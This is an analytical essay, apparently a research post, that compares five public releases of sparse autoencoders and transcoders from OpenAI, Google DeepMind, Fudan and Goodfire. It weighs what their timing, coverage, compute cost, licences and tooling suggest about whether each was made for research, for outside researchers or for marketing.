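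In the opening summary of Google DeepMind's forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team admitted that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools such as sparse autoencoders, but said it still hoped the suite would be useful to the community. The website post leaves this out. Much of the rest of the forum post is advice on which files to use, and it does not mention cancer or a record size. For most people who want to find the latents behind some behaviour, the team recommended autoencoders with about 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60. For tracing computations it recommended transcoders, possibly with only 16,000 latents, because the computing power needed for that work grows quickly.

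The admission deserves more weight than any of the praise, because it gave readers a reason to wonder how long the team would support the suite and could not help sell anything. The forum's readers were also the people most likely to spend months working with the autoencoders, so the team had more to lose by misleading them than by overselling to a casual visitor to the website. On the model card for one of the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind gave similar advice and listed the name and email address of a researcher, Callum McDougall, for questions about the files. Goodfire, in its announcement, instead invited people with models to study to get in touch.

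### Whether it matters that everyone claims to help

A sceptic could object that every laboratory says it wants to serve the community, so the claim carries no information. For the bare claim, this is nearly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institution would make it with a probability of 0.99 under the community reading and 0.95 under each of the other two. If the three readings start at one third each, the claim raises the community reading to

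$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.95 + 0.95} \approx 0.34$$

which is hardly a change. Silence would have been more informative. With the same numbers, an institution that made no such claim would bring the community reading down to 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. None of the four institutions was silent, so this test doesn't separate them.

The objection doesn't apply to the details that accompanied the claim, because these differed between institutions. Only Goodfire described its autoencoders as part of a product and directed researchers to that product for help. Only OpenAI devoted most of its announcement to a model whose autoencoders outsiders couldn't download. Gemma Scope asked outsiders to test whether the method worked at all, which a company would be less likely to do if it mainly wanted to look good. Such details can become weaker evidence over time, though. Llama Scope copied Gemma Scope's idea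 of listing research directions within three months, and if every laboratory adds such a list, it will show no more than the claim does now.

Even detailed statements give little evidence of how much each purpose mattered relative to the others. Goodfire named research and Ember without ranking them, and OpenAI didn't say whether it would have published the GPT-2 autoencoders if it had had no GPT-4 results to announce. Lieberum and colleagues came closest to a ranking by calling help for outsiders their main goal. But those ten researchers were describing their own work, and the managers who gave them the computing power were not co-authors.

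## The timing of the releases

Release dates are easy to check and may reflect a developer's motives. A research team usually publishes when it has finished, while a company that wants to answer critics or promote a product has a reason to choose the date. But something notable happens in AI nearly every week, so a release will usually fall close to some notable event even if nobody planned it that way.

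The table gives the time between each release and the publication of the model it was for, then between the release and other events that an outsider might connect with it.

| Release | Lag behind the model | Gap to other events |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 6 June 2024 | GPT-2 small (February 2019): over 5 years | Departures of Sutskever and Leike (14 and 15 May): 23 and 22 days; Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet (21 May): 16 days; critics' open letter (4 June): 2 days |
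| Gemma Scope, 31 July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B and 27B (27 June): 34 days; Gemma 2 2B (31 July): none | ShieldGemma (31 July): none |
| Llama Scope, 27 October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B (23 July): 96 days | Gemma Scope (31 July): 88 days |
| Goodfire, 10 January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B (23 July): 171 days; Llama 3.3 70B (6 December): 35 days | Ember (23 December): 18 days; next funding round (17 April): 97 days later |
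| Gemma Scope 2, 19 December 2025 | Gemma 3 (12 March): 282 days; its smallest size (14 August): 127 days | The team's strategy post (1 December): 18 days |

### How often chance produces a coincidence

Suppose that notable events happen at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year. The probability that at least one of them falls within $d$ days of a release, before or after it, is

$$P = 1 - e^{-2d\lambda/365}$$

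With twelve events a year and a limit of 30 days, this comes to $1 - e^{-1.97}$, or about 0.86. A release on a day drawn from a hat would therefore have a notable event within a month of it six times out of seven. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Notable events a year | Event in the 30 days before a release | Event within 30 days either side | All five releases within 30 days of an event |
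|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Twelve a year is a cautious guess. Neuronpedia's catalogue page *GPT2-Small* lists five releases of autoencoders for that model between February and July 2024. Excluding OpenAI's own release leaves four in six months, or eight a year, for one small model from 2019. New language models, funding rounds, resignations and results from rival laboratories would easily bring the total above twelve.

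The formula also assumes that events are evenly spread, but they cluster. This leaves longer gaps, so fewer random dates would fall near an event, but those that did would often fall near several. In the 30 days before OpenAI's release, two senior researchers left, the company broke up their team, Anthropic published a similar result, critics signed an open letter, and OpenAI launched a new flagship model, GPT-4o. A writer could pick any one of these to explain the release date.

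Very short gaps are more informative. At twelve events a year, the probability that at least one falls in the two days before a given release is about 0.06. With five releases, the probability that at least one follows an event that closely is about 0.28. A gap of a month therefore provides almost no evidence, and a gap of two days provides some, but not much. Evidence about the work itself, such as when it began and whether anyone had planned the release date in advance, is more useful.

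### OpenAI's three weeks

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-4 at a bad moment for the company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* recounted that Jan Leike followed a day later with a post that read only "I resigned". The two had led Superalignment, a team that worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people, and OpenAI then disbanded it. The company had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) reported on 21 May, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never got what it was promised.

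The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) appeared two weeks later. It argued that current and former employees should stay free to take their concerns to the public until a better process existed. Eleven of the thirteen signers worked or had worked at OpenAI.

OpenAI's paper appeared two days after the letter. Wired's *OpenAI Offers a Peek Inside the Guts of ChatGPT* (2024) connected the two, opening with the former employees' criticism and describing the paper as apparently aimed at showing that OpenAI was serious about AI risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 "thinks" in human-understandable concepts* treated the paper as research news, compared it with Anthropic's recent work and didn't mention the critics. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that two of the nine authors had left OpenAI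 within the previous month, but he drew no conclusion from it. Wired's reading is plausible, but it is inferred from the date, so it shouldn't count as additional evidence of OpenAI's motive.

Good evidence indicates that the work was under way long before these events. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* labels an earlier OpenAI autoencoder for the same model "Dec 2023", and the site lists the June suite as version 5. On 12 March 2024, Mossing, Bills and colleagues (2024), from the Superalignment team, published *Transformer Debugger*, a tool that uses sparse autoencoders to trace how small language models produce particular behaviour. Its contributors included Leo Gao, Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu, the four authors OpenAI named on its June announcement. Two former employees who signed the letter, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also helped with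 the research. Gao and colleagues thanked Saunders for an early program for viewing latents and Wainwright for initial ideas on how latents cluster.

The experiments would also have been very hard to complete in sixteen days. Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on activations from 40 billion tokens, fitted scaling laws on GPT-2 small and on a series of models built like GPT-4, and tested latents on 61 classification tasks. Their reference list includes websites they consulted on 21 and 24 May, and they cited Anthropic's new paper and adopted its definition of a dead latent, one that stays inactive for 10 million tokens. They therefore revised the text after Anthropic published, but very probably started the project earlier.

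OpenAI and Anthropic were working from the same ideas, which makes similar results at about the same time less surprising. For one of their scaling experiments, Gao and colleagues followed a method from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes from April 2024. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic commented on a draft of the OpenAI paper, and Gao and colleagues thanked Adly Templeton and Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, for discussions. OpenAI's team may therefore have known that Anthropic's paper was coming, and could have hurried. But hurrying would fit both the research reading and the marketing reading, because scientists also hurry when they are about to lose credit for an idea.

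The break-up of the team explains the timing of the paper's release on 6 June 2024 better than a conference deadline does. People who expect to move to other projects have a reason to finish their paper first, and in their acknowledgements Gao and colleagues thanked a manager, David Farhi, for supporting the work after Sutskever and Leike had left. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, closed its submissions on 22 May, which might explain why the paper was nearly ready by then, but not why it came out on 6 June.

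They also thanked Leike and Sutskever for "creating the research environment which made this work possible". A communications department that wanted the public to forget the departures would probably have preferred to omit that sentence and the two names on the author list. Their inclusion is modest evidence that the researchers controlled the text, though someone else could still have controlled the release date.

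Somebody could have held back a finished paper, or brought it forward by a few days, in order to answer the letter. Suppose that, before looking at the dates, an observer thinks there is a probability of 0.05 that OpenAI would time a finished paper to answer such criticism, and that a paper timed in this way would have an even chance of appearing within two days. Using the chance figure of 0.064 for the alternative, the probability that OpenAI timed the paper becomes

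$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.064} \approx 0.29$$

An observer who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.66. Reasonable people could hold either view, so the date doesn't settle the matter. Even the cynical answer would explain only why the paper came out on that Thursday, not why OpenAI had spent at least six months on autoencoders or why it released those for GPT-2.

Researchers were still using GPT-2 small heavily in 2024, as the catalogue shows, because it is small and well studied. Its age is therefore weak evidence against the community reading, which predicts tools for a current model. A stronger objection to that reading is that researchers already had the autoencoders they needed to start work on GPT-2 small. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had released a set for the residual stream at every layer in February, four months before OpenAI released its own.

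### Gemma Scope and Ember: releases beside a product

Google announced Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B and ShieldGemma together, so the shared date was deliberate. The larger Gemma 2 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, had come out 34 days earlier. The question is why Google combined the three announcements.

The developer blog suggests that the timing was promotional, but it may also have been practical. Outsiders could not have used the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B before the model's release, and publishing them early would have revealed that the model existed. If the team wanted to release one suite covering both the 2B and 9B models, 31 July was the first day it could do so. It could have released the 9B part in June or July and the rest later, but that would have meant two sets of instructions, two demonstrations and two rounds of approval.

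Lieberum and colleagues must have had the small model's weights before its release, because they can't have trained its autoencoders on the day it came out. No university could have released autoencoders for it that soon. Neuronpedia, which is independent of Google, also had its demonstration ready that day, so it must have received the autoencoders before the public did. The team thanked three people at Neuronpedia and 24 others for help and contributions. A launch involving so many people needs a date agreed in advance, and the product calendar provided one.

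Academic publishing had less influence on the date. Nanda and colleagues linked to the technical report on launch day, but Lieberum and colleagues did not post it as a preprint until August. According to the reference list of *Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on training autoencoders with less compute, the report later appeared in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. The workshop took place in Miami in November, and its organisers did not need Google to announce the tools on the same day as a model.

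A release on the day of a model launch fits both the marketing and the community readings. Suppose it has a probability of 0.5 under the marketing reading, 0.3 under the community reading and 0.1 under the research reading. If the three readings start out equally likely, their probabilities become 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. The date is fairly good evidence that Google DeepMind wasn't simply publishing the by-products of its own experiments, but poor evidence on whether it mainly wanted to help researchers or promote Gemma. It also overlaps with the evidence from Google's developer blog, because both came from the same decision.

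According to its blog, Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 and released the autoencoders 18 days later, on 10 January 2025. In the launch post, Goodfire had already promised to open-source the autoencoders "in the upcoming weeks" as part of its "commitment to research collaboration", so the free release was part of the plan for the product launch from the beginning.

Ember ran on these autoencoders and already supported both Llama models on 23 December, so the autoencoders must have existed by then, and training time can't explain the wait. Meta had published Llama 3.3 70B only 17 days before, on 6 December, so unless Meta gave it early access, Goodfire trained an autoencoder for that model in under three weeks. Goodfire explained in January that it could move quickly because it was building on its earlier work with Llama 3 8B. After training, it still had to write documentation and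 example notebooks, and Christmas and New Year fell within the 18 days. A company could also use the delay to give its paid service a head start, but 18 days over the holidays would give it only a small one.

Goodfire kept its promise promptly, which counts in its favour. A company that wanted only the goodwill could have made the announcement in December and never followed through, as companies often do when they promise to open-source something "soon". But a purely commercial company would also have had good reason to keep the promise, because breaking it within weeks would have annoyed the researchers it was inviting to try Ember.

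Goodfire announced its next funding round on Thursday, 17 April, 97 days after the release (SiliconANGLE, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding*, 2025). Start-ups negotiate such rounds for weeks or months, so the founders may well have been thinking about investors in January. But a young start-up is nearly always raising money or preparing to, so almost any release will come within a few months of a round. The link to Ember is far better evidence of a commercial purpose than the timing, because Goodfire stated that link in advance.

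### Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2: releases that followed the model

The Fudan team (He and colleagues) had no early access to Meta's models, so it could begin training on Llama 3.1 8B only when Meta published the weights on 23 July 2024. It released its 256 autoencoders 96 days later. Even if it spent all 96 days training, it finished an average of nearly three autoencoders a day, so training time is enough to explain the lag.

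The timing of Fudan's release mainly reflects what a university group could manage, and it does little to help decide between the research and community readings. The release came 88 days after Gemma Scope, which the team knew well, and a possible strategic motive is that a comparable suite for Llama would earn more attention if it was the first. But wanting to be first is normal in science, and releasing quickly would also have helped people waiting for tools. The team released the suite on a Sunday, which is odd for a publicity campaign but ordinary for academics who have just finished a paper.

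Google DeepMind took much longer to release Gemma Scope 2 than the first suite, which had a same-day launch. Gemma Scope 2 came out 282 days after the main Gemma 3 models, although the company presumably had access to them earlier. Part of the delay is easy to explain. Google didn't publish the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, until 14 August 2025, so a suite for every size couldn't have come out before then. Google DeepMind also used a training technique called Matryoshka, which nests smaller autoencoders inside larger ones. The paper that applied it to sparse autoencoders dates from March 2025, the same month as Gemma 3. The project was also much larger, with about 110 petabytes of stored data compared with roughly 20 for the first suite.

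A company that saw the suite mainly as promotion for Gemma 3 would have wanted to release it in March, when developers were deciding whether to adopt the model. By December most of them had decided. The delay hurt researchers less, because Gemma 3 was still the newest numbered generation and a thesis on it could run for another two years. The delay is therefore evidence that the suite was not mainly marketing, but only moderate evidence, because the company may have wanted to release it in March and been unable to do so until December.

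On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda announced that the team had changed direction. The strategy post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described a turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards more immediate safety problems. Yogesh reproduced the dated announcement in a critical reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Eighteen days after the announcement, the same team released its largest set of reverse-engineering tools to date.

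At the top of its forum announcement, Google DeepMind repeated that its researchers were losing interest in the method and linked to the reasons. This doesn't fit the suspicion that the company used an impressive release to soften the news. Nanda was evidently trying to publish the strategy post before his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he said he had published it at four o'clock the previous morning. The 18-day gap thus depends partly on the date of the talk, which had nothing to do with Gemma Scope 2.

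The team probably chose the other date because it wanted to finish before January. The suite came out on the last Friday before Christmas, with some of the supporting material unfinished. Neuronpedia's page for tracing computations with the new transcoders was due "shortly", and the organisers of ARENA, a training course, had yet to update their exercises. The date was also poor for publicity, but that is weak evidence, since Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December.

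The order of events is more informative than the size of the gap. According to the strategy post, the team had changed direction over the past year, the same year in which it was preparing the suite. Teams often abandon work halfway when their interests change, and nobody outside would have known if this one had. If the autoencoders had been only for its own research, the team would have had little reason to finish them for all five model sizes. This argument is weaker if most of the training was done before the team began to change direction, because publishing the results would then have taken little more work and given the staff something to show for their time. Outsiders don't know how much of the training was left at that point. If most of it was, the decision to continue is some of the best evidence in any of the five cases for the community reading.

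## Scale, coverage and cost

The smallest of the five releases contains two autoencoders and the largest contains several thousand. Budgets explain part of that difference, and the rest may reflect whom each team trained its autoencoders for.

In the table, K and M after a width stand for roughly a thousand and a million latents. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Release | Models studied | Autoencoders | Layers and sites | Widths | Training tokens for each |
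|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 small (124M) | Probably 120 | All 12 layers, five locations | 32K and 128K | – |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Over 400, or over 2,000 with sparsity variants | Every layer of 2B and 9B at three sites; three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | 4 to 16 billion |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | All 32 layers, three sites plus transcoders | 32K and 128K | – |
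| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | Layer 19 of the 8B model, layer 50 of the 70B model | – | – |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Ten Gemma 3 models, 270M to 27B | About 7,500 (estimate) | Every layer, three sites plus transcoders | 16K to 1M | Probably as in Gemma Scope |

### How the counts work

Lieberum and colleagues reached their figure of over 400 autoencoders by counting each combination of model, layer, site and width once. They trained several autoencoders with different L0 values for each combination, because some experiments need a sparser description and others a more accurate one. Counting them all gives over 2,000, or about five per combination. The 400 have more than 30 million latents in total, but Lieberum and colleagues expected many to overlap, so this isn't a count of distinct concepts.

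OpenAI did not state in its readme how many autoencoders it released. The readme's example code names five locations in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream after each of them, and the neurons inside the MLP. The code loads an autoencoder with 32K latents, and Neuronpedia lists another, *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, with 131,072. jbloom's partial copy of the set on Hugging Face, *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-attn-out-SAEs*, has files numbered up to 11, the last of GPT-2 small's twelve layers counting from 0. If OpenAI trained both widths at every location, the set has 5 × 12 × 2 = 120 autoencoders.

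The estimate for Gemma Scope 2 is calculated from Google DeepMind's description. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, each as a base model and a chat model, so there are ten models with a total of 376 layers. Each layer has twelve autoencoders (three sites, two widths, two levels of sparsity) and eight transcoders. That comes to about 7,500 autoencoders and transcoders, not counting the extra widths on four chosen layers of each model.

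Parameters give a fairer comparison than counts, because a wide autoencoder can be 64 times the size of a narrow one. Each of an autoencoder's two matrices holds as many numbers as the width multiplied by the length of the activation vector. For Llama 3.1 8B that length is 4,096. He and colleagues trained 128 autoencoders of each width, so Llama Scope has

$$128 \times 2 \times 4096 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) \approx 1.72 \times 10^{11}$$

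parameters. That is 172 billion, over twenty times as many as the model they describe. The same sum for Gemma Scope, with one sparsity level per combination, comes to about 220 billion. The university's suite was thus not far behind Google's on this measure, until one adds the sparsity variants.

### What full coverage is for

Researchers need every layer mainly for circuit analysis, which follows a computation through the model step by step. Suppose a model finishes "The currency of the country whose capital is Tokyo is the" with "yen". Latents for Tokyo might be active in an early layer, latents for Japan in a middle layer and latents for yen in a late one. A researcher with a single autoencoder on the late layer would see the answer but not how the model reached it. Residual-stream autoencoders on every layer would show where the latents for Japan first become active, but not whether attention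 moved that information from another token or an MLP produced it at the same token. The researcher would also need autoencoders at the attention and MLP sites to distinguish the two.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how latents affect one another. Google DeepMind explained in the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper that if a researcher holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is linear. The researcher can then calculate the contributions separately and add them up. If a layer in between has no transcoder, its contribution is missing from the sum.

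For steering, which means changing a model's behaviour, Google DeepMind recommended residual-stream autoencoders on only a few layers. Goodfire chose a single layer in each model, about 60% of the way through. It tested its autoencoders partly by steering Llama to "talk like a pirate" or sound melancholy or anxious in reply to greetings, writing tasks and factual questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored how well Llama did this from 0 to 10. These are tests of a control that a paying customer would use. Using one layer also keeps a commercial service simple, because each additional autoencoder is another large file to load and maintain.

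Goodfire had made a similar choice earlier. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* explains that the company passed over the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs because some of their latents seemed to be active far too often. Investigating this properly would have delayed its first research preview, so Goodfire put "simplicity & velocity" first. That is a natural choice for a company preparing a launch, but many academics with a deadline would make it too.

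Covering only one layer is weak evidence of a commercial aim on its own. Gao and colleagues also ran their experiments on one layer of each model, five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 family and two thirds or three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, depending on how one counts. Goodfire's single layer matters because Ember ran on it, but Goodfire had already disclosed that in its announcement, so the single layer adds little new evidence.

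Gao and colleagues used layer 8 of GPT-2 small in their paper, but OpenAI released autoencoders for all twelve layers. A wish to support outside researchers would explain the extra layers, but so would the team's other research. Its Transformer Debugger traced behaviour through small models, so the team had its own use for autoencoders on many layers. Fudan's coverage is similarly ambiguous, because members of its team had already published work on circuits.

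Google DeepMind's researchers also study circuits, but their own work doesn't so easily explain why they trained at five sparsity levels for every site. A team tracing circuits for itself would normally settle on one or two. Lieberum and colleagues needed several levels to plot how accuracy changes with sparsity, and stored activations made it easy to retrain, but a handful of layers would have been enough for that plot. Training every layer at several levels looks like preparation for users whose needs the team couldn't predict. It is the clearest sign in the design of the five releases that a team was working for outsiders.

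### What each release added

Researchers studying GPT-2 small already had public autoencoders when OpenAI released its suite. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with twelve autoencoders of about 25,000 latents each. Each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens. Bloom said an earlier 20-hour run cost about $10, and at that rate the whole set cost less than $20. Within a day, a reader found an error in the training code. Bloom checked and reported that the autoencoders were still quite good.

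Neuronpedia's catalogue lists two more sets before June, one for attention outputs in March and one from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in May. Apollo trained its autoencoders to preserve the language model's predictions as well as rebuild its activations. OpenAI had already covered the MLPs in a set that the catalogue dates to December 2023. In an older readme, apparently for that set, OpenAI reported 32,768 latents at each of two locations in every layer and about 64 million training tokens.

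By June, outsiders could already examine the residual stream, attention and MLPs of GPT-2 small, but the tools came from different groups and used different methods. OpenAI applied a consistent method at five locations and released autoencoders over five times as wide as Bloom's. This was a real improvement for circuit work, but it opened no new model to outsiders, and even a hobbyist could already afford to study GPT-2 small. Other groups adopted OpenAI's method more widely than its weights. Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, builds on TopK, and Google DeepMind's multi-layer tools used a variant of "Leo Gao's sparse kernels", code that saves computing by skipping inactive latents.

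Bloom made his suite in a mentoring programme under Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, Google DeepMind researchers who later co-wrote Gemma Scope. About six months before Gemma Scope's release, they helped him publish tools for other researchers outside the company, on a model from one of Google's competitors. This suggests that they wanted to support outside research even when it did not promote Gemma.

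Gemma Scope met a greater need than OpenAI's suite did. Earlier work on modern models had mostly covered a single layer, so outside researchers who wanted to trace circuits had to use small or old models. Llama Scope met the same need for Llama, a rival model family with many users.

Goodfire's smaller autoencoder came 75 days after Fudan had covered every layer of the same model. It still added something different, because Goodfire built it on earlier work with a collection of a million chatbot conversations, while Fudan used general text, mostly from the web. Goodfire's larger autoencoder was a more important addition, because it covers a model with 70 billion parameters and none of the other four releases includes a model above 27 billion. But the larger model takes about 140 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, more than most university groups have on one machine. Those groups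 could rent the hardware or use a service that already ran the model, such as Ember.

Gemma Scope 2 extended coverage to chat models, which matter most for questions about refusals and jailbreaks. It also added tools that span several layers, including the cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLP outputs of many layers together. This helps when a model represents one concept across several layers. A cross-layer transcoder's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so Google DeepMind trained it only for the two smallest models.

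### What the releases cost

Lieberum and colleagues wrote that they used over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. To turn this into a number of operations, one can use a common rule of thumb: training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so 20% is

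$$0.2 \times 6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Gemma Scope fully covers two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Google trained the 9B model, which has about 9.2 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and Gemma Scope used about a seventh as much. Gemma Scope used about twice as much compute as the training of the 2B model, which has 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

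Adding up the training compute for every width, layer and site in the published list of autoencoders, assuming five sparsity levels each, gives about $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. This is close to the total, so the released autoencoders account for most of the compute, which leaves little room for large private experiments. The match could be partly luck if the number of sparsity levels varied a lot between sites. Covering every layer and site took about two thirds of the sum. Nearly a third went to the autoencoders with a million latents, although Google DeepMind trained those on only three layers of each model.

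Lieberum and colleagues report that an autoencoder with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day, or 195 chip-hours. Assuming an outsider can rent such a chip for $2 an hour, one autoencoder costs about $400, or about $9 per quintillion ($10^{18}$) FLOP. A company with newer chips might pay $2 per quintillion FLOP. The next table applies these two prices to all five releases.

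| Release | Estimated compute, in $10^{21}$ FLOP | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15 to 1.2 | $300 to $10,000 |
| Gemma Scope | 63 | $130,000 to $570,000 |
| Llama Scope | 1 to 8 | $2,000 to $75,000 |
| Goodfire | 0.1 to 0.9 | $200 to $8,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | About 170 | $350,000 to $1.6 million |

All figures except those in the Gemma Scope row could easily be several times too high or too low. The ranges for OpenAI, Fudan and Goodfire assume 1 to 8 billion training tokens, and the range for Gemma Scope 2 assumes 8 billion. Goodfire's announcement also omits the width, so the estimate uses 65,000 latents. That guess has little effect on the estimate because most of the cost came from running the 70B model to produce the activations. All five rows exclude failed runs, storage and salaries.

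Storage could cost an outsider as much as the chips. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million gigabytes. At an assumed retail price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost $450,000 a month, and the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for the second suite would cost about $2.2 million. Google evidently pays far less, since Lieberum's team calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They suggested that anyone short of disk space generate activations during training and discard them.

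Salaries may well have exceeded both. The first report has ten authors, and if each spent three months on it at $400,000 a year, their time cost $1 million. The second suite seems to have needed fewer people. Google DeepMind's list of contributions credits Callum McDougall with most of the project, which built on training code that colleagues had written for the first. The project also saved computing by starting the chat-model autoencoders from the finished base-model ones and training them a little further. A team that was losing interest in the method could still produce the second suite because it mostly took one committed researcher and a lot of chips.

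### What the cost meant to each institution

Even at the higher price, the computing for Gemma Scope cost less than the roughly $670,000 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in every minute in 2024. A better sign of Google's priorities is that it let an interpretability team use twice as much computing as it took to train Gemma 2 2B. The total was about 280,000 chip-hours on the older chips, or a thousand chips for twelve days, and other teams at Google would certainly have found a use for them.

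Llama Scope could have been a significant expense for Fudan. The university group in the earlier example, with a budget of $500,000 a year, would spend 15% of it on the suite at the top of the cost range and less than 1% at the bottom. Two Shanghai institutes were partners in the work and may have supplied the chips. The suite is a costly signal only if its cost was towards the upper end of the range. Even then, the expense shows that the group badly wanted the suite, but not whether it wanted it for itself or for others.

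OpenAI and Goodfire spent so little on training the weights they published that the cost isn't evidence of their priorities. OpenAI's whole set of GPT-2 autoencoders must have taken a tiny fraction of the compute used for its GPT-4 autoencoder. Goodfire's final training runs probably cost less than one or two good laptops, although its engineers' time cost far more.

The low cost makes Goodfire's narrow coverage more informative. Covering three sites in all 80 layers of the 70B model, with the same assumed width and 8 billion tokens, would take about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or between $26,000 and $120,000 of computing. Goodfire raised $50 million three months later. Storage and engineering would have added to the cost, and a start-up can't easily spare staff. Still, Goodfire could probably have afforded to publish a suite, rather than just the layers its product used, if its main aim had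 been to equip circuit researchers.

### Whether size was the publicity

A large suite is also good publicity, and Google DeepMind promoted Gemma Scope 2 as the largest release of its kind by an AI laboratory. In the same paragraph, it cited 110 petabytes of activations that the team stored for training. That figure shows only Google's storage capacity, since the activations are of no use to anyone who downloads the weights. Fudan University also advertised scale by putting "Millions of Features" in the title of its paper.

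Google DeepMind, however, seems to have put coverage ahead of impressive numbers in its first suite. It trained autoencoders on every layer and site of Gemma 2 2B, which a student can run on a home computer, but on only three layers of Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the three models, and at one width. A single enormous autoencoder on the 27B model, with "100 million features", would have impressed journalists more than a complete set of attention outputs. Lieberum and colleagues also gave the number of autoencoders as "more than 400" in the text and left the larger figure, over 2,000, to a footnote.

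The objection has more force against the second suite. This time the 27B model got full coverage, and the website post emphasized this. But the post gives a total of over a trillion parameters, when counting every sparsity level, transcoder and chat version would give roughly seven trillion. Google DeepMind also spent compute on work with little publicity value. On selected layers, it trained some autoencoders again from different random starting points so that researchers can test whether a latent reflects something in the model or only an accident of training.

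## Licences, tools and what was withheld

Outsiders can do little with a large suite of sparse autoencoders if they can't load it, check it or find out what its latents represent. All five releases included the weights, but they differed in almost everything else outsiders need.

| Release | Licence | Training code | Evaluation results | Help with the meaning of latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MIT | Yes | Paper, mostly on one layer | Free viewer with sample passages |
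| Gemma Scope | CC-BY-4.0 | Teaching version in a notebook | Scores for every autoencoder | Free demo and pages on Neuronpedia |
| Llama Scope | Apache-2.0 | Yes | Paper, across the suite | The team's own tools, with Neuronpedia pages later |
| Goodfire | Meta's Llama licences | None announced | L0 only | Through Ember, with an API key |
| Gemma Scope 2 | CC-BY-4.0 | Teaching version in a notebook | Technical report | Free demo and pages on Neuronpedia |

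The licences hardly affect what a researcher can do. OpenAI put its repository under the MIT licence, He and colleagues chose Apache-2.0, and Google DeepMind chose CC-BY-4.0 for both suites. All three let people use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the legal notices or give credit. Goodfire released each autoencoder under the licence of the Llama model it was made for. Meta's licences also allow commercial use, but with more conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies with over 700 million monthly users.

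Fudan also trained on a Llama model but didn't attach Meta's terms, so Goodfire may have attached them only out of caution. Doing so didn't protect Goodfire's business, because a competitor could still have hosted the same autoencoders. If the release was marketing, we would expect restrictions on commercial rivals, so this is slight evidence against that reading.

Anyone using a sparse autoencoder also needs the language model, so the stricter of their two licences matters in practice. Google makes people log in and accept its custom licence before they can download Gemma 2. Users of Llama Scope have to accept Meta's terms for Llama. GPT-2 small has no such step, so OpenAI's release came with the fewest conditions, though only because it was for an old model. Google chose a more generous licence for its autoencoders than for Gemma 2, but gave up little control by doing so.

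### Running and checking the autoencoders

Gemma Scope was the easiest suite for a beginner to use. Neuronpedia set up a browser demo of one autoencoder, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and a tutorial showed how to load others. The team also released Mishax, an internal tool for reading activations inside Gemma models. According to the list of contributions in Lieberum and colleagues' paper, Lewis Smith wrote the tutorial and Arthur Conmy led the work on early access and open-sourcing. Outside testers tried the suite before launch. The team didn't need to do any of this to document its own experiments, so the preparation is good evidence that it meant the suite for the wider research community.

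The other institutions expected more of their users. OpenAI's readme has one installation command and about two dozen lines of example code, which is enough for a programmer but not for a newcomer. Fudan supplied its own software. In November 2024 its researchers still listed as "in progress" support for Neuronpedia and for SAELens, a popular library for loading autoencoders. They later added links to both, along with a notebook. Goodfire's example notebook ran through Ember, although people could also download the weights and write their own code.

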